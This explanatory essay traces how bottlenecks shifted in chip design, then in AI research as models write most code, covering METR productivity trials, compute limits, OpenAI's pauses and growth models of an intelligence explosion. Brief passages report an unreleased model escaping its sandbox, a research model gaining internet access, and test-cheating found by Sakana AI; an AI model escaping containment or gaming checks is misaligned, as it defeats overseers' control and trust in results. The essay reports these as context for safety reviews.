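Kahng and colleagues reviewed the cost model in 2016 and thought it was still unknown how to credit design automation for the benefits that reach finished products. Some of the shortfall in design may not appear as cost at all, because a project can finish on time and within budget and still produce a chip less dense than the process allows. They report that each new process since 2007 could have doubled the density of leading processors, but density rose by a factor of only 1.6 per process. After three generations, that leaves a processor with about half the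 density the process allows.

### When verification grows faster than the chip

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but the roadmap's model chip grew 16-fold. In the imaginary project of 100 units, a tool that made logic design ten times as fast cut the total to 64 units. To see the effect of growth, suppose the company now uses the tool to design a chip twice as large.

Logic design, layout and everything else take twice as long as before. Verification grows faster, because the added blocks can interfere with the old ones as well as fail on their own. If it grows as the size to the power of 1.5, it takes:

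30 × 2^1.5 ≈ 85 units

| Stage | Original project | With the tool | Twice the size, with the tool | Twice the size, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design | 40 | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| Layout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Verification | 30 | 30 | 85 | 85 |
| Other | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 153 | 225 |
| Verification's share | 30% | 47% | 56% | 38% |

The project now takes 153 units, about 50% longer than before the tool was available, and verification takes 56% of that time. The tool still saves time, because the same chip would have taken 225 units without it.

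The tool explains most of the rise in verification's share, because doubling the design alone would have raised it only from 30% to 38%. The extra 55 units of verification all come from the larger chip. Whether the tool indirectly caused those too depends on why the company doubled the design. If the company would have built the larger chip anyway, the tool saved 72 units and added no verification. If the larger chip was feasible only because the tool had reduced the work of logic design, the tool also led to the extra verification.

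The exponent of 1.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. If verification had grown in proportion to the chip, its share would have stayed at 47%. With an exponent of 1.5, a second doubling would raise the share to 64%, and it would keep climbing. Industry surveys show no such rise between 2012 and 2020, although chips kept growing. The true exponent may be close to 1, or verification tools may have improved fast enough to hide the difference. In this example, they would have had to become 41% faster relative to the rest of the design work with every doubling.

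### Three causes and the traces they leave

A stage can become the bottleneck because other stages got faster, because easier design created more work for it, or because the physics of the chip changed. These causes often operate together, but they affect the hours a stage takes differently, and slower design would have prevented only some of the bottlenecks.

| Cause | Hours in the limiting stage | With design as slow as before |
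|---|---|---|
| A leftover share | Unchanged | A smaller share of a longer project |
| Work that grows because design got cheaper | Higher | Less work, because chips would be smaller |
| New physics | Higher | The same problem |

Analog design is an example of a leftover share. Programs could synthesise digital logic but generally not analog circuits. In 2001 the ITRS reported that analog accounted for a growing part of design cost and called for an end to "the analog design bottleneck". Ten years later it still considered automated analog design an open challenge. The hand-drawn datapath of Intel's Pentium is another example, although it had also become more complex. Human review of designs by AI agents is also a leftover share for now, because people review at the same speed as before while the agents write RTL much faster.

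Embedded software grew mostly because hardware design had become cheaper. The use of identical cores doubled hardware engineers' measured productivity in 2009 but gave programmers more software to write. Power limits and customers' demand for new functions also added to the programmers' work.

Verification's share of chip design work grew both because other tasks shrank and because there was more to verify. The shrinking of other tasks can explain why verification engineers became a larger part of the team, but not why Intel needed around 70 of them for the Pentium 4. Intel needed that many because the processor had 42 million transistors, and it could hardly have designed a chip that large by hand.

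The tools also created some work. ITRS cites a 2001 Dataquest estimate that making different design programs work together accounted for 30% of total design costs. Engineers had to translate data between formats and repeat steps when the translation introduced errors. A team that drew its gates by hand would have had much less of this work but would have needed far more engineers.

Timing closure and power became bottlenecks mainly because of new physics, although automation made both problems worse. Much of the effort in tools goes into keeping up with physics, as Kahng and colleagues' tests of a leading layout program show. They ran versions released between 2010 and 2015 on the same designs. In a 45-nanometre process, the oldest version's circuits used 13% more wire and 9% more power than the newest version's, so five years of releases brought a modest improvement. In the newer 28-nanometre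 process, the two oldest versions couldn't finish one of the designs and left more than 5,000 violations of the manufacturing rules. Much of the later versions' value was that they could do the same job in the newer process.

Bryant and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2001 between "problems of the large", which come from the number of transistors, and "problems of the small", which come from their size. They thought validation limited how soon a chip could go on sale, and that both kinds of problem contributed to this. Engineers had to check whether they had designed what they wanted and whether the factory would produce what they had designed.

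This evidence suggests that automation helped make verification and software bottlenecks, mostly by making larger chips affordable. It contributed less to the problems with timing and power. In the simplest version of bottleneck migration, automating one task leaves the remaining tasks with a larger share of engineers' time. That can explain part of the change in where engineers spent their time, but not why timing, verification and software each came to need more work than before.

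### Old bottlenecks that stayed

People in the industry have often described the shift as cleaner than it was. Bailey (2012), in *Synthesis no longer the killer app*, wrote that verification and software had replaced the design flow as the bottleneck. McGrath (2006), in *Design productivity can grow by 8X, says Synopsys VP*, reported that John Chilton of Synopsys had told a conference that the limit had moved from whether chips would work, or work fast enough, to the time and resources needed to finish them. Chilton said this less than two years after Intel had given up on Tejas, when making processors faster had become harder than ever, and his company sold software that promised to save time and resources.

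Layout was still causing trouble in 2018. At a panel that Cadence organised that year, engineers from large chip companies said they had to cut a chip into blocks of one to three million cells, because the layout tools gave much worse results above two million. SemiWiki reports that they wanted blocks of 20 to 30 million. A chip with 60 million cells would then need three blocks instead of 30. Each extra block adds work, because engineers have to decide where it goes and how much of the clock period it may use. Place and route had been automatic for decades by then, but chips had become too large for the tools to handle well in one piece.

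The panel also said that saving power caused timing problems. When many gates switch at once, the supply voltage around them dips and they slow down. The effect is larger on chips that run at a low voltage. A path that meets timing on its own may therefore fail when nearby gates are switching, and this was difficult to simulate for a whole chip with the tools.

The roadmap never identified a single bottleneck. The 2001 edition already described verification, embedded software and power as critical, and the 2011 edition repeats the passages on verification and software almost word for word. Both editions also call for a roughly 50-fold increase in productivity over what was possible at the time, even though productivity had risen 13-fold in between by the roadmap's own figures. The forecasters may have left old text in place, but if the targets were serious, the productivity required rose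 about as fast as the productivity achieved.

Bottlenecks can move even when the industry has several at once, because each project has its own limiting stage. Software may delay a phone chip in the same year that verification delays a server processor. Repeated improvements also tend to make the stages more equal in length. In the original example, the first tool leaves 4 units of logic design, 20 of layout, 30 of verification and 10 of other work. If later tools halve verification and then layout, the project takes 39 units, of which verification takes 15 and layout 10. Doubling the speed of verification again would make the project only 1.24 times as fast, and doubling the speed of any other stage would help less.

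## Where the delay goes when AI writes the code for AI research

In chip design, engineers who got faster tools often had to wait for verification, software or human review. AI researchers may now be in the same position, because AI models write most of the code at leading AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026 how their research has changed, and outside researchers have tested how much time AI saves. People have reported many impressions of what has become slow but have measured few delays.

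### From an idea to a released model

A research project at an AI company starts with an idea for improving a model, such as a new way to choose its training data. Researchers write code to test the idea, then run an experiment, usually on a small model first because computing power is scarce. They analyse the results and decide whether to try the idea on a larger model. The company adds the successful ideas to its next main model, tests that model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and decides whether to release it.

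| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Proposes experiments and next steps | Choose the problems and set the direction |
| Code | Writes most of it and looks for bugs | Direct the work and review changes |
| Experiments | Runs them and improves results against a fixed goal | Decide which ones deserve computing power |
| Analysis | Finds the causes of failures | Decide which results to trust |
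| Safety testing | Looks for ways out of the closed test environment | Investigate incidents and weigh the evidence |
| Release | – | Approve use by staff, then by the public |

The first four rows follow Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last two mostly follow OpenAI. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025.

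Claude is also good at improving an experiment when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speedups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

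Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

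### Eight times as much code to review

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law and reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. It doesn't report how long changes wait for a reviewer, so the claim reflects the company's impression.

The impression is plausible. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes, reading eight times as much code at the same speed would fill an eight-hour day.

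At Anthropic, Claude now reviews every proposed code change before it is merged. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. If eight times as much code contained eight times as many of these bugs, and the reviewer caught a third of them, more than five times as many as before would still get through. The real number depends on how reliable Claude's code is. Many of Anthropic's staff think it is now about as good as code written by people, but the company doesn't give bug rates for either.

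The volume of code is growing elsewhere too. According to Anthropic, developers made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in all of 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. These figures don't measure how long developers wait for a review.

Review and other work can slow researchers down without strictly limiting their output. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has estimated what eight times as much code implies for research (Kwa 2026). Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and analysis. Even if coding took no time, they could run only twice as many experiments and write twice as much code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much, so Kwa concludes that the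 other work isn't a strict bottleneck. He estimates that coding agents alone have made a researcher about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with him.

The argument fails if much of the extra code contributes little to research. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4, and Kwa's estimate falls to roughly a doubling. People also use AI to write things they would not have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. If most of Anthropic's extra code were like this, planning and analysis could still be a strict bottleneck.

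### Trials and surveys of AI's effect on speed

METR has also measured how AI changes the time people take to complete tasks, in a series of experiments that began in 2025. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Date | Design | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task | 16 developers, 246 tasks | 19% more time with AI (2% to 39% more) |
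| From August 2025 | Same | 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025 | Same | 47 new developers | 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more) |
| February–April 2026 | Survey | 349 technical workers | Median of 3 times the speed and 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| Published November 2026 | Newer or older AI model at random, same task for everyone | People optimising a training script | Same result in 4.4 hours instead of 8 |

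The first trial now matters mainly as history. METR's summary, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes developers working on mature open-source projects they had known for five years on average. They mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that they thought afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. A task that took 100 minutes without AI actually took them 119 minutes with it, but they would have guessed 80.

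The next trial covered more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) considers its results unreliable. By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks in case METR made them do those without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. It therefore thinks the time saved with AI was probably greater than the trial found.

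*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a gain of only 12% on the submitted tasks that developers expected AI to help with most, compared with 6% for all tasks. The tasks that developers held back would have to be very different from these to bring the average anywhere near a doubling.

Coding agents also created a new measurement problem in the trial. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they couldn't say how long either had taken.

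Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's judgement. METR (2026) asked its 349 respondents about speed and value separately, because AI can make a task much faster without making it worth doing. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, and learn almost nothing from it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimates of the added value were much lower. Asked to look back to March 2025, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work worth 1.3 times as much, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown at about that time. The respondents were different people doing different work from those in the trial, so their estimates may have been right.

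METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

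The newest trial avoids the problem of held-back tasks by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained AI model to a new use. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

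That is a large gain from one model to another, but METR didn't include a group without AI, so nobody can compare the result directly with the slowdown of early 2025. The task also suited AI because a clock could measure success. Since METR counted only the hours people actively worked, the trial can't show whether the time saved would have gone into waiting for a reviewer or for computing power.

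### Waiting for computing power

When agents do the work, an experiment takes less human time but still needs chips. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents then closed 97% of it in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour.

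People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic sells. Testing whether a result carries over requires experiments on large models, which use far more computing power than experiments on small ones. If agents produce ten promising results a week where people used to produce one, the company has to decide which few to test at full size. Anthropic reports that its staff already have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue.

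The best outside evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Their main measure, an index of benchmark scores, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

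Anthropic's estimates had been a little lower. In April it estimated that the effect of AI was well short of a doubling, and thought AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. In August it said publicly that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

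Engineers were therefore merging eight times as much code while the models improved perhaps twice as fast. Some of the difference may come from wordy or unimportant code. The rest suggests that other parts of research haven't sped up nearly as much as coding.

Computing power is one place the delay may go. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips, since otherwise they can't find out which ideas work. Counting those extra chips separately, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, AI alone would have sped up progress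 by a factor of less than 1.5, and Anthropic avoided a shortage of computing power only by expanding the supply. His estimate depends on how much Anthropic expanded that supply.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is consistent with Anthropic's complaint about code review, because slow review can reduce the benefit of faster coding without cancelling it. But the public can't check either account. Anthropic removed the details of bottlenecks from METR's report, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it thought this material could help its competitors.

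### Pauses and release reviews

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest measured delays because they have dates. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was slowing the development of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

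OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that this time the company paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Together the pauses lasted about 25 days. They may have delayed OpenAI's next release by less than that, because researchers could still write code and plan experiments.

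During the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. In November, OpenAI described separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and use by outsiders. A model now has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before OpenAI releases it. Training runs have no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

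Like verification in chip design, these reviews could take up a growing share of the time between models even if they never get slower. Suppose a company takes 20 weeks to develop a model and four to review it. If AI halves the development time, the review's share rises from 17% to 29%. But more capable models may need longer reviews. If the review doubles to eight weeks, it takes 44% of the total, and the new model arrives after 18 weeks instead of 14.

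The review required before staff may use a new model can slow research as well as release. If the model would make researchers 1.8 times as fast, as Fable 5 did on METR's task, then during a two-week wait they do two weeks' work instead of 3.6. Few research tasks are likely to speed up that much, but the delay affects every later stage of the next project.

Monitoring also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing power at 20% during development and predicts longer gaps between releases. If every run needs 20% more computing power, the same chips can support about 17% fewer runs.

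OpenAI's pauses happened because its models had become capable enough to do damage if they got out, and the company didn't trust its safeguards to hold them. As with the power limit in chip design, a new hazard created work that hadn't been necessary before. Faster coding wasn't the direct cause, but AI probably brought the problem forward by helping researchers build such models sooner.

Unlike a wire's delay, the length of a safety review is up to the company, and competition gives companies a reason to keep it short. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR, which was in the middle of its assessment at the time, found that Anthropic was speeding up.

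Outsiders can't easily tell whether safety work is short of resources. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

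### Conference papers and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Scientific publishing has a similar problem with review. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions at each of its last two editions. *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026), the conference's public list, lists 1,665. If every paper gets three reviews, reviewers will have to write about 5,000 reviews instead of about 2,400.

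In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee blames AI for making it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits authors to five submissions each, publishes the submissions with their names, and requires each paper to have a video in which an author explains the work. Authors must therefore spend time showing that they understand their results, which reviewers would otherwise have to judge from the text alone. Reviewers may use AI too, so the extra papers needn't double their reviewing time. Submissions have increased, but nobody has yet measured whether decisions take longer.

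Faster writing doesn't have to overload reviewers if a program can do the checking. In August 2026, Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They wrote it in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step. This took about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

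The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab that helped build their platform. Reading it all at 1,000 lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would take a person six and a half years, but nobody had to because Lean checked the proof. The platform linked the theorems in a tree, so dozens of agents could work on different branches at once and build on any theorem Lean had accepted.

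Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended, so it would have accepted an agent's proof of a slightly different statement. Anthropic therefore used another program to confirm that the proved statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathlib's statement served as a trusted reference, like Spike in the VerCore project. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved.

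People had also supplied the main ideas, since the agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, thought the result showed a great deal about what computers could now check but nothing new about mathematics.

Some AI research can be checked automatically in a similar way. Agents can try thousands of versions of a training script without a person reading each one, because a program can test them as it tests kernels. Such tests are easier to cheat than Lean, as Sakana AI found. Other questions can only be checked by running another experiment. For example, researchers still have to train a large model to find out whether a training method that works on a small one also works on it.

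## Whether shifting bottlenecks limit how fast AI research can accelerate

If AI systems take over more of AI research, progress could keep accelerating, or its pace could level off at a limit set by whatever AI can't speed up. Some expect such a limit because some tasks still need people and experiments need computing power. Others think companies can avoid a lasting limit by moving general AI systems to each new bottleneck.

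### Tasks that only people can do

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied how automation affects growth when an economy needs many different tasks and no task can fully replace another. As machines make the automated tasks cheap, the tasks that people still do account for a growing share of total cost and eventually limit how fast the economy grows. Economists call this a Baumol effect. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this effect is why the three economists treated full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

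Charles Jones now calls such tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can invert a matrix, a standard calculation, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that machines' productivity at individual tasks in the US economy has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Even so, they forecast only 4% more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each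 other* (2026).

These forecasts cover the whole economy, including work such as building houses and nursing patients. AI research is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success, so *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says companies may well automate it before most other work. The forecasts' dates are therefore a poor guide to AI research, but AI research could still have weak links.

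Tadepalli applied the argument to AI research directly. In his model, people leave the tasks that AI can do and concentrate on the rest. If h is the share of tasks that still need people, and AI labour is unlimited, research can speed up by at most:

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Nobody has measured it for AI research, so Tadepalli borrowed a value of 0.61 from an economic model of automation.

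| Tasks that still need people | Limit if tasks can't replace one another (σ = 0) | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |

The limit depends heavily on σ and rises as AI learns to do more tasks. Research can therefore keep accelerating even if a few weak links always remain, provided their share shrinks quickly enough.

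### More researchers with the same chips

An AI system that could do every research task would still need computing power for its experiments. Economists often describe how two such inputs combine with this formula:

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

Y is the pace of progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether from people or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight a reflects how much computing power matters today, and r reflects how easily labour can replace it. The elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is 1/(1 − r).

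Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, sets a at 0.5 and keeps K at 1. If r is −1, the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L)

Ten times as much labour then makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on work that never speeds up. With K at 1, the ceiling for any negative r is a^(1/r). When the elasticity is 1, r is 0 and the formula becomes √(KL), which has no ceiling.

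| Research labour | r = −1 (elasticity 0.5) | r = −0.4 (0.71) | r = −0.2 (0.83) | r = 0 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

A thousandfold increase in labour is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. If AI systems as good as expert researchers needed about as much computing power as today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

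However, a chip running an AI researcher can't also run an experiment. If a company moved half its experimental chips to running AI researchers, K would fall to 0.5 and every ceiling in the table would halve. At r = −1 the ceiling would then be 1, so even unlimited labour would make progress no faster than it is today.

The ceiling also depends on a, the weight given to computing power. If a were 0.1, the ceiling at r = −1 would be 10 instead of 2. The formula is therefore useful for comparing assumptions, but it can't predict a speed limit until somebody measures both a and r inside an AI company.

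### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' own choices. If people and computing power can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. They therefore fitted this equation:

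log(K/H) = constant + σ·log(w/p)

Here H is the number of employees, w is their wage, p is the price of computing power, and σ is now the elasticity between computing power and labour. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year, and the data come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research work in that period.

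They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee if wages double relative to the price of computing power. Any value above 1 means there is no ceiling.

Because larger models may need larger experiments, they then tried a second version that replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

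The two results conflict because raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more computing power per employee, which looks like substitution if computing power is measured in calculations. If it is measured in large experiments, the same companies kept paying for them as their price rose, which suggests that people couldn't replace the experiments.

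The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of that used for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments each company could run constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond when experiments become more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

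The research group Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. The elasticity estimates would stay the same if the true share for experiments was higher than a third but constant, but both could be wrong if that share changed over the decade.

The first result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, although they describe their findings as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. An estimate below 1 means there would be a ceiling after all, but at a = 0.5 it would be more than 300 times today's pace.

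Other evidence on large experiments is also mixed. Davidson argues that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. Algorithms kept improving anyway. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements most helpful at large scale need the most computing power to find and test.

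Some algorithmic improvements may also be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an extreme case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate a model's capability by multiplying the computing power used to train it by the quality of its algorithms, but count quality only up to the level of the computing power. If both are 10, the capability is 100. If AI researchers raise the quality to 1,000 and the computing power stays at 10, the capability is still 100.

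Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on labour and computing power inconclusive. They instead estimate how much more productive AI would have to make research for progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. By their rough calculation, making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, that gain in capability would have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

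Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain was about 9% per point. They spread the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, so the true figure is probably lower. But the gain per point also seems to be rising, and companies have since released stronger models. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

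### Moving AI to the next bottleneck

Davidson accepts that computing power could limit AI research but doubts that the limit is low. Economists' estimates of r, mostly from industries such as manufacturing, range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones, which have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

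He also points out that the estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. Using them to predict the effect of a million times as much labour is a very long extrapolation. The estimates also don't account for workers becoming smarter or thinking faster, only for changes in their number.

Davidson's argument about adapting methods draws on earlier work by Charles Jones. Jones suggested that companies can't make good use of many extra workers straight away, but over time they invent ways of working that suit the new mix of labour and capital. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is therefore closer to 1 in the long run. This takes years in factories, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

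He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In the table, those two values give similar results for ten times as much labour (2.8 and 3.2) but very different ones for a million times as much (24 and 1,000). Limited computing power might therefore slow the early part of an acceleration only a little but the later part a lot. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that companies could increase effective training computing power 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as extra chips.

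Some people go further and expect AI to remove any bottlenecks that remain. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a forecast in which automated engineers end up "solving all the remaining bottlenecks" to automating everything else. For example, if coding becomes fast and code review becomes the bottleneck, a company can assign the same AI model to review code.

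This works only if the model is good at the new task and the task has room for improvement. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on that process can't raise this above 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. A process can also be close to its own limit. If a kernel already uses half of what a chip can do, no AI system can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

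Tadepalli tried to estimate whether AI is taking over tasks quickly enough to avoid a stall. He started from METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI models can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculated that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed people.

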